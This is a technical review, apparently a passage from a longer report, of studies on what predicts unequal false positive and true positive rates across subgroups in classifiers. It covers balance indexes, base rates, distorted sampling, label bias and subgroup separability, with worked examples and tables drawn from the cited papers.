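Comparing base rates would have given the same warning. The paper does not list them for the equal-sized groups, but its appendix gives enough information to bound them. The areas with a minority share of at least 20% include 1,176 that are "not deprived". Group 5 contains all of these, and any number of its 825 extra areas could also be "not deprived". Between 18% and 32% of areas in group 5, the group with half the FPR, are therefore "not deprived", compared with 55% to 58% in the first four groups combined.

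### Changing the data instead of comparing groups

In an earlier version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing the cause experimentally. They altered the dataset, recomputed the discrepancies and checked whether the classifier's accuracy became more or less even across the bands. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the five bands' accuracies, which was 4.20 percentage points in the original data.

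In one alteration they cut every band to 125 areas, the size of the smallest. Each band's average discrepancy from the others rose, for example from 0.24 to 0.33 for the 40–60% band, and the standard deviation of the bands' accuracies rose from 4.20 to 4.83. They suggest that the method may be detecting differences that worsen bias. But a random sample of a band's areas differs from the whole band only by chance, so the higher discrepancies must come from sampling noise or from the latent classes, which the software refitted to a much smaller dataset. The rise in the standard deviation is also well within what chance would produce. With a fifth of the areas held out, each band's accuracy is measured on about 25 areas, which gives a standard error of 6 points at an accuracy of around 90%.

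The other alteration made the labels "deprived" and "not deprived" equally common. Yuan and colleagues presumably did this within bands, because the labels were already almost balanced over the whole dataset, with 15,892 deprived areas and 15,918 others. This time the average discrepancy fell in every band, for example from 0.31 to 0.14 in the 20–40% band and from 0.36 to 0.18 in the top band. The standard deviation of accuracy fell to 1.82.

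Discrepancy and unevenness fell together, as they should if the paper's claim is true. But Yuan and colleagues had changed the balance of outcomes, and they thought the unequal balance might be contributing to the bias. If much of the discrepancy is a difference in base rates that shows up in the features, removing that difference should shrink the discrepancy, whether or not the discrepancy itself affects unevenness. The test also concerns accuracy, which can be equal in two bands with quite different FPRs. Separating the two explanations would require bands with equal base rates whose features still differ by varying amounts, and enough deprived areas in each band to measure the FPR.

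## Group sizes and outcome balance as predictors

Several teams have tested whether counts of people and labels can predict unequal errors. Subgroup sizes predict FPR gaps poorly. Label counts can do better, but the main experiment that tested them changed several things at once. In the census experiment, the difference in base rates ranked the FPR gaps about as well as the cosine discrepancy did.

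### Four indexes of balance

Balance indexes describe how evenly a dataset divides into subgroups. Ecologists use some of them to measure species diversity. Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin adapted four balance indexes to run from 0, for the most uneven split, to 1, for subgroups of equal size. In the formulas, m is the number of subgroups and fᵢ is the share of people in subgroup i.

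| Index | Formula | Split of 90/10 | Split of 50/50/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | m/(m − 1) × (1 − Σfᵢ²) | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Shannon | −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ / ln m | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Simpson | (1/Σfᵢ² − 1) / (m − 1) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Imbalance ratio | smallest fᵢ / largest fᵢ | 0.11 | 0 |

With only two subgroups, all four indexes rise whenever the smaller subgroup's share rises, so they always rank datasets in the same order. The choice of index then affects only the threshold for calling a dataset imbalanced. With three or more subgroups, the order can differ between indexes. For example, an 80/10/10 split is more balanced than a 50/50/0 split by the imbalance ratio, but less balanced by the other three indexes.

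### The Turin studies

Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati (2021), in *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk*, computed the indexes for 30 attributes, such as sex, age and parents' education, from six datasets on reoffending, credit, income and school grades. Two datasets, including COMPAS, already had risk scores, and the researchers trained a logistic regression for the rest. They then measured the gaps in error rates and selection rates between subgroups, averaged over all pairs. If imbalance predicts unequal errors, the rank correlation between balance and the gaps should be strongly negative.

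| Index | FPR gap | FNR gap | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Shannon | −0.09 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| Simpson | −0.18 | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| Imbalance ratio | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.51 |

The indexes were worst at predicting gaps in the false positive rate (FPR). With 30 attributes, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about −0.36 to be unlikely to be due to chance, and none of the four correlations with the FPR gap is that strong. In the data on Portuguese grades, students were spread almost evenly across mothers' occupations (a Gini index of 0.93), yet the average FPR gap between occupation groups was 54 points. In COMPAS, men far outnumber women, but the FPR gap between them rounds to zero.

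Small samples may partly explain the stronger correlations for false negatives. Vetrò and colleagues measured gaps as absolute values, which small samples inflate just as they inflate distances between distributions. Suppose two subgroups both have a true FPR of 10%. With 500 true negatives from each in the test set, the measured gap will average about 1.5 points. With 990 from one and 10 from the other, it will average about 7 points. Imbalance is therefore associated with larger measured gaps even when the true error rates are equal.

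In a second study, *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022) varied balance experimentally. They resampled five datasets to create 4,500 versions in which the rarer sex made up from 1% to 50% of the people. Resampling by sex alone changes each sex's features and base rate only by chance, so it is a fair test of group size.

Gaps tended to be larger when balance was very low, but this pattern came mainly from the three datasets with between 395 and 1,000 people. In the two largest datasets, with about 30,000 people each, the FPR gap did not grow as balance fell. The smallest dataset's test set has about 118 pupils, so when one sex makes up 1% of them, its error rates depend on one or two pupils. Sampling noise would produce this difference between large and small datasets.

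Mecati and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the indexes detect unfairness. They suggested treating a dataset as risky if its Shannon index is below 0.5, Gini below 0.4, Simpson below 0.3 or imbalance ratio below 0.15. With two subgroups, a dataset falls below these cut-offs when the smaller subgroup contains less than about 11% to 13% of the people, depending on the index.

Later that year, Mecati, Adrignola and colleagues (2022) reported very different cut-offs in *Identifying Imbalance Thresholds in Input Data*. They resampled the data for eight prediction tasks, trained four types of classifier on each version, and looked for a level of balance above which gaps would stay small. For sex, their typical cut-off for the imbalance ratio was about 0.6, which would trigger a warning whenever the smaller sex made up less than 38% of the data.

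On new resamples of the same datasets, these cut-offs were right about 70% of the time. About 85% of the warnings were correct, and about 75% of the cases with large gaps got a warning, but so did about 70% of the cases with small gaps. If these averages described a single set of cases, around 84% of them would have had large gaps, and warning every time would have been right more often than using the cut-offs. The correlation between balance and the FPR gap was only about −0.07 for sex, and practically zero for attributes with more than two subgroups.

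Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, used credit card data from Taiwan and combined sex with four levels of education to form eight subgroups, such as women with a university degree. Lower balance among these subgroups was moderately associated with larger gaps between them. The gaps measured for sex alone and for education alone explained only about 40% of the variation in the FPR gap among the eight subgroups. Checking sex and education separately could therefore miss a gap between the combined subgroups.

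Mecati and colleagues also measured balance across combinations of subgroup and outcome, such as "women who defaulted". For sex and for education, including the outcome made the indexes worse at predicting gaps in FPR and FNR, but better at predicting differences in how often a flag is correct. For the eight combined subgroups, the imbalance ratio showed the opposite pattern.

Such an index mixes differences between subgroups with the rarity of the outcome. About 22% of the customers defaulted. If two subgroups were the same size and both had this default rate, the four cells would contain 39%, 39%, 11% and 11% of the customers. The imbalance ratio would be 0.28, which looks uneven even though the subgroups do not differ in either respect.

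### Comparing labels in four health datasets

Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza (2025), in *Bias Propagation in Health AI*, tested four measures based on counts of people or labels. One is "class imbalance", which despite its name compares the sizes of two subgroups. Two others are KL divergence and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, computed on the labels instead of the features. With only two labels, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the difference in base rates.

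The fourth measure is conditional demographic disparity in labels. For women, the unconditional version is their share of all negative labels minus their share of all positive labels. The conditional version calculates this difference separately at each level of another variable, then averages the results, weighted by the number of people at each level.

Suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and 75 of the men but only 25 of the women have high blood pressure. In both sexes, 75% of people with high blood pressure have heart disease, compared with 25% of people without it. If heart disease is the positive label, women have 62.5% of the negative labels and 37.5% of the positive ones, a disparity of 0.25. Among people with the same blood pressure, women make up the same share of both labels, so the conditional disparity is zero and blood pressure accounts for the difference in labels.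 The error rates can still differ. A classifier that flags everyone with high blood pressure has an FPR of 50% for men and 10% for women.

Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza made two versions of the training data for each of four health datasets, one with more extreme values of these measures and one with values closer to zero. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees and random forests on ten splits of each version. The table shows the average accuracy for each sex and the KL divergence between the labels of men and women.

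| Dataset | Training data | Training cases | KL | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Original | 241 | 0.20 | 86% | 80% |
| | Imbalanced | 211 | 1.35 | 86% | 81% |
| | Balanced | 155 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis (artificial) | Original | 5,280 | 0.08 | 81% | 95% |
| | Imbalanced | 1,530 | 0.47 | 71% | 94% |
| | Balanced | 3,114 | 0 | 80% | 94% |
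| Glioma (brain tumours) | Original | 670 | 0.01 | 86% | 86% |
| | Imbalanced | 332 | 0.60 | 65% | 82% |
| | Balanced | 93 | 0.03 | 82% | 83% |
| Diabetes | Original | 183,579 | 0.002 | 86% | 84% |
| | Imbalanced | 53,217 | 1.06 | 53% | 83% |
| | Balanced | 1,002 | 0 | 85% | 82% |

In the heart data, KL rose almost sevenfold, but the accuracy for each sex hardly changed, and Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza report that false positive and false negative rates were also similar. Each test split had only about 20 women, so a moderate change could have gone undetected. In the psychiatric data, the balanced version had equal numbers of men and women and equal base rates, but accuracy was still 14 points lower for women, so group sizes and base rates could not have predicted that gap.

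The diabetes data show the largest effect. Accuracy for women fell from 86% to 53%. Only about 15% of the people had diabetes, so missed cases can account for at most about 15 of the 47 percentage points of error. The rest were false positives, so women's FPR must have been at least 37%, compared with at most about 16% originally. For men, accuracy barely changed because most did not have diabetes, but the models now found almost none of those who did.

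The measures were less helpful for age. In the same imbalanced version, the KL divergence between people over 24 and younger people rose from 0.24 to 0.90. Accuracy fell from 85% to 66% for the over-24s, the privileged group in the study, and from 83% to 71% for the younger people. The larger divergence accompanied worse predictions for both groups, but accuracy fell more for the privileged group than for the younger people, the group an analyst would have worried about.

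Rodrigues and Recamonde-Mendoza conclude that high values often go with lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups, but their method makes it hard to say why. To create the imbalanced diabetes data, they deleted 85% of the women without diabetes and 85% of the men with it, along with some other cases. If 150 out of 1,000 women have diabetes, deleting 85% of those without it leaves 128 women without diabetes and all 150 with it. The subgroup shrinks to 278 people and its base rate rises from 15% to 54%. Its features change too, because women with diabetes differ from those without it in weight, blood pressure and other characteristics.

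Size, base rate and feature discrepancy thus changed together. Size is unlikely to be the main cause, because a balanced training set of only 1,002 people gave 85% accuracy for women. The class-conditional discrepancy is also an unlikely explanation, because deleting people at random within each sex and outcome doesn't change how the features are distributed within those groups.

The researchers altered only the training data, so the test data kept the original base rates. If men and women at a hospital really have different rates of disease, that difference would usually appear in both the training and test data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about distorted sampling than about real differences in outcomes.

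### How distorted sampling changes the predictions

Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, worked out what happens when a training set contains too many positives from one subgroup. Take people in that subgroup with the same features, a share p of whom are truly positive. If each positive is Δ times as likely to enter the training data as each negative, positives and negatives arrive in the proportion Δp to 1 − p. The odds of a positive outcome in the training data are then

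Δ × p/(1 − p)

A model that learns the training data perfectly will multiply the predicted odds for everyone in that subgroup by Δ. If the classifier flags people with a predicted probability of at least 0.5, it will flag members of that subgroup whose true probability is at least 1/(1 + Δ), which is 20% when Δ = 4. Oversampling positives therefore works like a lower threshold for one subgroup, which raises its FPR and lowers its FNR.

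This explains the diabetes result well. Keeping all the women with diabetes but only 15% of the healthy ones makes Δ about 6.7, so a model that uses sex will flag women whose true probability is as low as 13%. The deletion was reversed for men, so Δ is 0.15 and the model will flag only those whose true probability is at least 87%, which hardly any man would reach. The protected attributes were among the five most important features in the imbalanced versions of three of the four datasets, including this one, especially for the tree-based models.

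Distorted sampling can also reverse an FPR gap. In the earlier example of calibrated scores, the subgroups had base rates of 50% and 30% and, at a threshold of 0.5, FPRs of 36% and 14%. If the training data contain three times too many positives from the second subgroup, its base rate in those data is 56%, and its members with a true probability of 0.3 get a score of 0.56. The classifier now flags them, and the subgroup's FPR rises to 49%. A measure that compares labels would fall from 20 points to 6, although the FPR gap is now 13 points in the opposite direction.

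Ravishankar and colleagues tested their result on COMPAS by oversampling women who had reoffended, with values of Δ up to 10. They checked the predictions with Bias Scan, an algorithm that searches all combinations of subgroups for the one whose predicted risks most exceed its actual outcomes. For both logistic regression and a random forest, the excess was close to the theoretical value. When they oversampled only white women, this remained true of the random forest but not of the logistic regression. The logistic regression had no term for being both white and female, so it spread a smaller distortion over all women and all white people. After they added that term, its excess was also close to the theoretical value.

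They also applied the method to 760,489 police stops in New York from 2008 to 2012, where the outcome was whether the person stopped was Black. As a less biased comparison, they used only the stops in which the circumstances gave at least a 10% chance of finding a weapon. In the most affected subgroup, the odds that the person was Black were an estimated 2.7 times as high in the full set of stops as in the comparison set. The excess in the predictions was about 16% below the theoretical value, probably because the real distortion varied within the subgroup.

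Someone with only one dataset doesn't know Δ. A base rate of 56% may be real or may come from oversampling, and every measure that counts labels gives the same value in both cases. Ravishankar and colleagues had a second, less biased dataset for comparison. Their result also doesn't apply if a subgroup is only too small, because dropping half of its members at random, regardless of outcome, leaves the odds unchanged.

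### When the size of a subgroup matters

Group size can still affect error rates, and a simple equation shows when. If a classifier doesn't see subgroup membership, the probability it learns for people with features x is an average over the two subgroups, A and B:

P(Y=1|x) = w × P(Y=1|x, B) + (1 − w) × P(Y=1|x, A)

where w is subgroup B's share of the people with those features. If 40% of such people in A and 70% in B have a positive outcome, the average is 46% when w is 0.2 and 55% when w is 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then excludes them in the first case and flags them in the second. If the two subgroups have the same outcome relationship, w drops out and group size makes no difference, given enough data.

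Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, use this to prove a lower bound on the FNR gap. They assume that, just below the threshold, people in the smaller subgroup are more likely to be positive than people in the larger one with the same features, and that the smaller subgroup has more than its share of the positives. The gap is then at least a constant times the amount by which the larger subgroup's share of the data exceeds one half. They prove a similar bound for unequal base rates. The constants depend on how many positives lie just below the threshold, so the bounds are more useful for explaining how imbalance causes a gap than for predicting its size.

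Experiments that change only group size mostly find little effect. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2023) drew samples of 1,100 people from US census income data. They varied the share of women from 1% to 99% while keeping the base rate at 50% for both sexes. With six types of classifier, the gaps in error rates changed little. These gaps were signed, so chance errors in opposite directions could cancel out over the 50 repetitions, unlike in the Turin studies, which used absolute gaps.

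When Brzezinski and colleagues instead varied the base rate and kept the sexes equal in number, the FPR gap became unstable once negatives were rare. For instance, with only one true negative in each subgroup, each FPR can only be 0% or 100%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that randomly removing members of one subgroup from synthetic data had no effect except in degenerate cases. Ceccon and colleagues found no clear effect of underrepresentation when the labels were unbiased.

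### Two results from chest X-rays

The best evidence that a subgroup's share of the training data can predict performance comes from anomaly detectors, which train only on images of healthy people and then score each new image for how unusual it is. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained such detectors on three large collections of chest X-rays. They varied one subgroup's share of the training images from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed. They measured performance with a form of AUC that combines everyone's true positive rate with the false positive rate of a single subgroup.

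Performance for a subgroup rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. The correlations were 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, but only about 0.40 for white patients alone. A straight line between the results at 0% and 100% predicted performance at other shares with an average error of about 0.006 or less. These predictions were far more precise than those from the balance indexes, but they require first training two detectors, one at each extreme.

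An analyst also can't tell from the share alone which subgroup will have worse results. In one collection, detectors trained on equal numbers of men and women scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Results in that collection were most equal when the training data included no men. In the other two collections, they were most equal when the training data was 70% and 80% women.

The linear relationship makes sense for an anomaly detector. If few of its training images show young people, a healthy young chest differs from most of what it was trained on and gets a high anomaly score, so false positives rise. A supervised classifier instead learns what separates ill people from healthy ones. If fluid around the lungs looks the same in young and old patients, the classifier can also learn to recognise it in young patients from images of old ones.

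Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran the supervised version of this test. They fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets in which one subgroup's share varied from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection of chest X-rays that Meissen and colleagues had also used. The classifier was equally accurate for old patients whether it was fine-tuned only on old patients or on none. But for skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data included no images from that source.

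A subgroup's share of the earlier training data, the earlier model's performance on that subgroup, and the balance of its outcomes did not predict whether it would benefit from a larger share of the training data. The benefit did correlate with how far apart the two subgroups lay in the earlier model's internal features. Alloula and colleagues also prove a limited version of this. If the total variation distance between the subgroups' internal features is small within each outcome, then retraining only the model's last layer with different subgroup shares can have only a small effect on one subgroup's accuracy in particular.

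The distance in that proof is a class-conditional discrepancy, so comparing features can help show when group sizes are worth counting. An analyst can measure this distance before training the final model if a suitable earlier model exists. The experiments cover four datasets and measure accuracy and loss, so they don't establish that the distance also predicts gaps in false positive rates.

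## Biased labels and features that reveal group membership

A classifier can make more errors on a subgroup even when that subgroup makes up half of the dataset, if its recorded outcomes are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of wrong labels and underrepresentation on the same datasets. They either removed members of a disadvantaged subgroup from the training data or changed some of their labels, then measured the error gap on unaltered test data. Changing labels usually widened the gap much more than removing people did, but mainly when the features revealed subgroup membership.

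### Removing people and flipping labels

Ceccon and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. They split one of the tabular datasets, the Adult census data on income, by gender and again by marital status, so there were eight pairs of dataset and attribute. The classifiers did not receive the attribute as an input. The researchers trained ten models for each condition, and the results below come from logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

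They measured the gap in true positive rate (TPR), the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive, which is one minus the FNR. "Positive" here means a favourable outcome, such as a high income, or a disease that needs treatment. In the COMPAS data it means not reoffending. A TPR gap there is the kind of gap that ProPublica reported as a gap in false positive rates, because ProPublica counted reoffending as positive.

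| Dataset and attribute | AUC of helper model | TPR gap, original data | Subgroup removed | 20% of its positives flipped | All its positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
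| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged subgroup never moved the gap by more than three points. Removing all of it moved the gap by at most seven points, except in the Adult dataset split by gender. The chest X-ray gap also rose, from one point to six, but almost half of those images are of women, so removing them also removed nearly half the training data.

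The choice of model affects the gap more than the table shows. With random forests, removing women from Adult raised the gap from 10 points to 30, while removing the disadvantaged communities from the crime data lowered it from 33 to 16. Removing a group completely can change the gap a lot, but not always in the expected direction.

Flipping labels usually did more harm than removing people from the training data. In the Adult dataset, recording one in five high-earning women as low earners did as much harm as removing every woman. Recording all of them as low earners raised the gap to 55 points.

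In the table, removing a subgroup never produces a larger gap than flipping a fifth of its positive labels. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that leaving a group out may be better than including it with slightly wrong labels, though they urge readers not to use this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. The largest difference, for marital status, only weakly supports that conclusion. The gap was 29 points without unmarried people and 43 with some of their labels flipped, but removing them also reduced the gap compared with including them with correct labels.

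### How wrong labels stay within one subgroup

Suppose that, among people with the same features, a share p have a positive outcome in both subgroups. The records turn a random share f of subgroup B's positives into negatives. If a share w of the people with those features belong to B, a classifier that fits the records perfectly learns the probability

p × (1 − w × f)

At a threshold of 0.5, it flags only people whose true probability is at least 0.5/(1 − w × f).

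Suppose the records miss a quarter of B's positives. If the subgroups are equally large and the features reveal nothing about membership, w is 0.5 for everyone, and the true probability has to reach 57% in both subgroups. If the features reveal membership completely, w is 1 in B and 0 in the other subgroup, so the true probability has to reach 67% in B but still only 50% in the other. If B is only a tenth of the data and the features reveal nothing, the required probability is 51% for everyone, because the other people's correct labels offset most of the effect of B's missing positives.

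Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derive the two extreme cases. They note that when the features reveal nothing about group membership, performance falls for every subgroup, so measuring the gap between subgroups won't detect the bias.

When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all the positive labels of Black defendants in COMPAS, the TPR fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap shrank by two points, but the classifier became almost useless. With a support vector classifier instead, both rates fell to zero and the gap vanished. In the chest X-rays, which reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, the TPR fell from 44% to 3% for women and rose from 46% to 52% for men.

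Jones and colleagues tested the idea on eleven pairs, each combining a medical image dataset with an attribute such as sex. The helper model's AUC ranged from 0.642, for sex in retinal photographs, to 0.986, for sex in chest X-rays. For each pair, they relabelled a quarter of one subgroup's positive cases as negative, trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. The mislabelling did not significantly reduce accuracy for any pair with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled subgroup fell further as the AUC rose, while accuracy for the other subgroup mostly held steady.

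All the pairs above the 0.9 cut-off come from chest X-ray collections, while those below it come from skin or eye images. The X-ray collections are also far larger, which makes small changes easier to detect. The experiment alone therefore can't show that separability caused the difference in results.

Ceccon and colleagues provide a better test, because they varied separability within a single dataset. They repeatedly removed the feature most strongly correlated with the attribute and retrained the models, until the helper model did no better than chance. In both Adult and Folktables, flipping labels widened the gap less as the helper's AUC fell. Removing features can also discard information about the outcome, but these results and the derivation together make a convincing case for the mechanism.

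### What happens to false positives

Label bias that marks positives as negatives acts like a higher threshold for the affected subgroup, so it should lower that subgroup's FPR as well as its TPR. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a second model identified perfectly (AUC 1.00). For comparison, they divided the images at random into three groups, which no model could tell apart.

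In each experiment, the researchers recorded 30% of one subgroup's patients in the second-densest category as not dense. They then set a common threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on correctly labelled validation data.

| Subgroup with wrong labels | Share of images | Its TPR, before and after | Its FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random third | 33% | 91.6% → 91.0% | 10.6% → 10.6% |
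| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% → 75.0% | 6.9% → 1.3% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% → 78.0% | 17.0% → 8.7% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% → 89.8% | 10.0% → 9.6% |

For GE, wrong labels opened a 13-point TPR gap with Hologic and narrowed the existing FPR gap from 7 points to less than 2. An analyst who checked only false positives would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

Hologic's rates barely changed because its images largely determine the common threshold, which moved down to restore the overall FPR. The lower threshold affected the other subgroups, and GE's FPR rose from 17.0% to 22.8% even though its labels were correct. Wrong labels in a majority subgroup can therefore cause false positives in a minority subgroup.

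Even with the original labels, the FPR ranged from 6.9% to 17.0% across the three manufacturers. All three had a helper AUC of 1.00, so the AUC could not have ranked these gaps. Manufacturers are not demographic groups, but the mechanism depends only on whether the features reveal group membership.

### What the helper model's AUC predicts

The AUC of a helper model measures a difference between subgroups, so the eight pairs in the table can be used to test whether such differences predict unequal error rates. Ceccon and colleagues note that flipped labels do the most harm in datasets with strong proxies, but they don't calculate how closely the AUC correlates with the gap. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from their tables.

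The same tables make it possible to recover the FPR gap, which the paper doesn't report. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. If every gap is the advantaged subgroup's figure minus the disadvantaged one's, then

FPR gap = TPR gap − 2 × gap in balanced accuracy

Rounding in the published figures makes the result uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the correlations for FPR are approximate. They are based on the size of the gap, regardless of its direction.

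| Gap across the eight pairs | Correlation with helper AUC | Correlation with base-rate difference |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, original labels | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| TPR, all positives flipped | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| FPR, original labels | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| FPR, all positives flipped | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |

With the original labels, the helper's AUC is nearly useless for ranking the gaps, while the difference in base rates ranks them well. When all positives in the disadvantaged subgroup are mislabeled, the AUC ranks the gaps better. The base-rate differences in every row come from the original labels.

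With only eight pairs, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and two of the pairs come from the same dataset. Without the chest X-rays, the correlation would be 0.75 instead of 0.17.

The chest X-rays are the most informative case because they separate two factors that go together in the other seven pairs. In those pairs, subgroups that are easier to tell apart also tend to have more different base rates (a rank correlation of 0.86), so one can't tell which factor matters. In the chest X-rays, men and women are almost perfectly distinguishable, with an AUC of 0.998, but their base rates are 41% and 40%, and the TPR gap is one point. When the labels are correct and base rates are similar, information about sex may not help a model predict the label.

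Jones and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they froze their trained disease models and retrained only the last layer to predict the subgroup. Models trained on wrong labels had encoded more information about subgroup membership when the images revealed more of it. This association was not significant for models trained on the original labels.

Another chest X-ray study, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), also found the smallest performance gap for the most recognisable attribute. The AUC for recognising the subgroup was 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race, while the performance gaps were 1.6, 4.1 and 8.7 points respectively. Disease was about equally common in men and women but varied with age and race. The study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the base rate, so part of the pattern is an artefact of the metric.

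In Ceccon and colleagues' data, the size of the gap also depends heavily on which error rate is measured. In Adult by gender, flipping all positives raised the TPR gap from 8 points to 55, but the FPR gap only from about 8 to 9, presumably because the classifier already had so few false positives among women that the rate could hardly fall further. In the chest X-rays, the FPR gap rose from about 3 points to 20, with women having the lower rate.

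Helper AUC is therefore best read as a measure of how far a classifier could confine wrong labels to one subgroup. It does not measure whether the labels are wrong.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose the Data Bias Profile to detect wrong labels as well. It is a set of three numbers that an analyst can calculate from one dataset. The first, representation difference, is the advantaged subgroup's share of the data minus the disadvantaged subgroup's share. The second, separation difference (SD), is their measure of label bias and uses the scores of a base classifier. The third is the helper model's AUC.

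SD is the average of two differences. The first is the classifier's AUC within the advantaged subgroup minus its AUC within the disadvantaged one. The second is the probability that the classifier ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative, minus the probability that it ranks a disadvantaged positive above an advantaged negative. If many of the disadvantaged subgroup's positives are wrongly recorded as negatives, the classifier should rank that subgroup's people less well, and SD should rise.

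It rose in nearly every dataset when the researchers flipped labels, while the other two numbers stayed about the same. In COMPAS it barely rose, although flipping labels there had ruined the classifier for both subgroups.

SD can be large even when every label is correct. In the earlier example of calibrated scores, with base rates of 50% and 30%, the AUCs within the subgroups are 0.82 and 0.77. Across subgroups, the two probabilities are 0.91 and 0.64, counting ties as half. SD is therefore (0.05 + 0.27)/2 = 0.16, mostly because the base rates differ.

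The within-subgroup half can also miss a gap in false positives. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites two studies in which chest X-ray models ranked patients about equally well within each race but had different false positive rates at the same threshold.

Ceccon and colleagues demonstrate the profile on two datasets. Adult, grouped by marital status, has a high SD and a helper AUC of 0.99, while both numbers are low for Folktables. The profile correctly indicates that Adult has a greater risk of unequal errors and would benefit more from removing a proxy. Dropping the feature most correlated with the attribute greatly reduced the gap in Adult but hardly changed it in Folktables.

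Two datasets can't show that the profile predicts gaps in general, and the difference in base rates alone would have ranked these two correctly. It is 38 points between married and unmarried people in Adult, and 6 points between ethnic groups in Folktables. The difference in representation would have ranked them in the wrong order, since the disadvantaged group is about half of Adult but only a tenth of Folktables.

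The researchers call the profile a proof of concept. It covers only three kinds of bias, and only attributes with two values. It doesn't cover features that are measured less accurately for one subgroup, or important features that are missing from the data. It also can't distinguish a real difference between subgroups from biased records because, as Jones and Glocker point out, opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well.

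### When the test labels share the bias

Ceccon and colleagues could detect the harm from flipped labels because they tested on the original labels. But a developer normally splits one dataset into training and test data, so both contain the same kinds of labeling errors.

Suppose two subgroups, A and B, each have 200 ill and 800 healthy people. In A, the records are correct, and a classifier finds 160 of the ill people and wrongly flags 80 healthy people. In B, doctors recorded only the 100 advanced cases. A classifier that learns from these records finds 80 of the advanced cases and none of the 100 early ones, and wrongly flags 80 healthy people. Measured against the records, the FNR is 20% in both subgroups, but the true FNR in B is 60%.

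A better classifier might also find 80 of the early cases in B. The records list those 80 people as healthy, so B appears to have 160 false positives among 900 negatives. Its measured FPR is 18%, compared with 10% in A, although the true rate is 10% in both. Anyone who picked the classifier with the smaller measured error gap would therefore pick the original one, which misses most of B's illnesses.

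Biased labels can also distort the choice of threshold. When Stanley and colleagues set the threshold on validation data that had the same wrong Hologic labels as the training data, correctly flagged dense tissue counted as false positives. This raised the threshold, and Hologic's true TPR fell to 51.8%, compared with 89.8% when the validation labels were correct.

Two studies of image segmentation, in which a model outlines an object, had both correct and biased labels for the same images. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used breast scans with tumour outlines by experts and by software. The software's outlines were worse for younger women. A model's gap in accuracy between age groups was 40% larger when measured against the software's outlines than against the experts' outlines. Training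 on the software's outlines made the true gap 66% larger.

The model's internal features hardly separated the age groups in a two-dimensional plot. If the plot represents those features well, the gap can grow even when they don't reveal age. The software may draw certain kinds of tumour badly, and a model could learn those mistakes from the tumours' appearance. The model would then do worse on younger women if they have more of these tumours. The derivation above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that mistakes are random within a subgroup.

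In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) drew the outlines too small in some images of women's faces and left the outlines of men's faces unchanged. When they raised the affected share from half to three-quarters, the measured gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, but the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

Biased labels also increased the MMD between men and women in the model's internal features, from 0.10 when none of the women's images were affected to 0.29 when all were. A discrepancy calculated from a trained model's features may therefore partly measure label bias the model has learned, whereas one calculated from the raw images would not.

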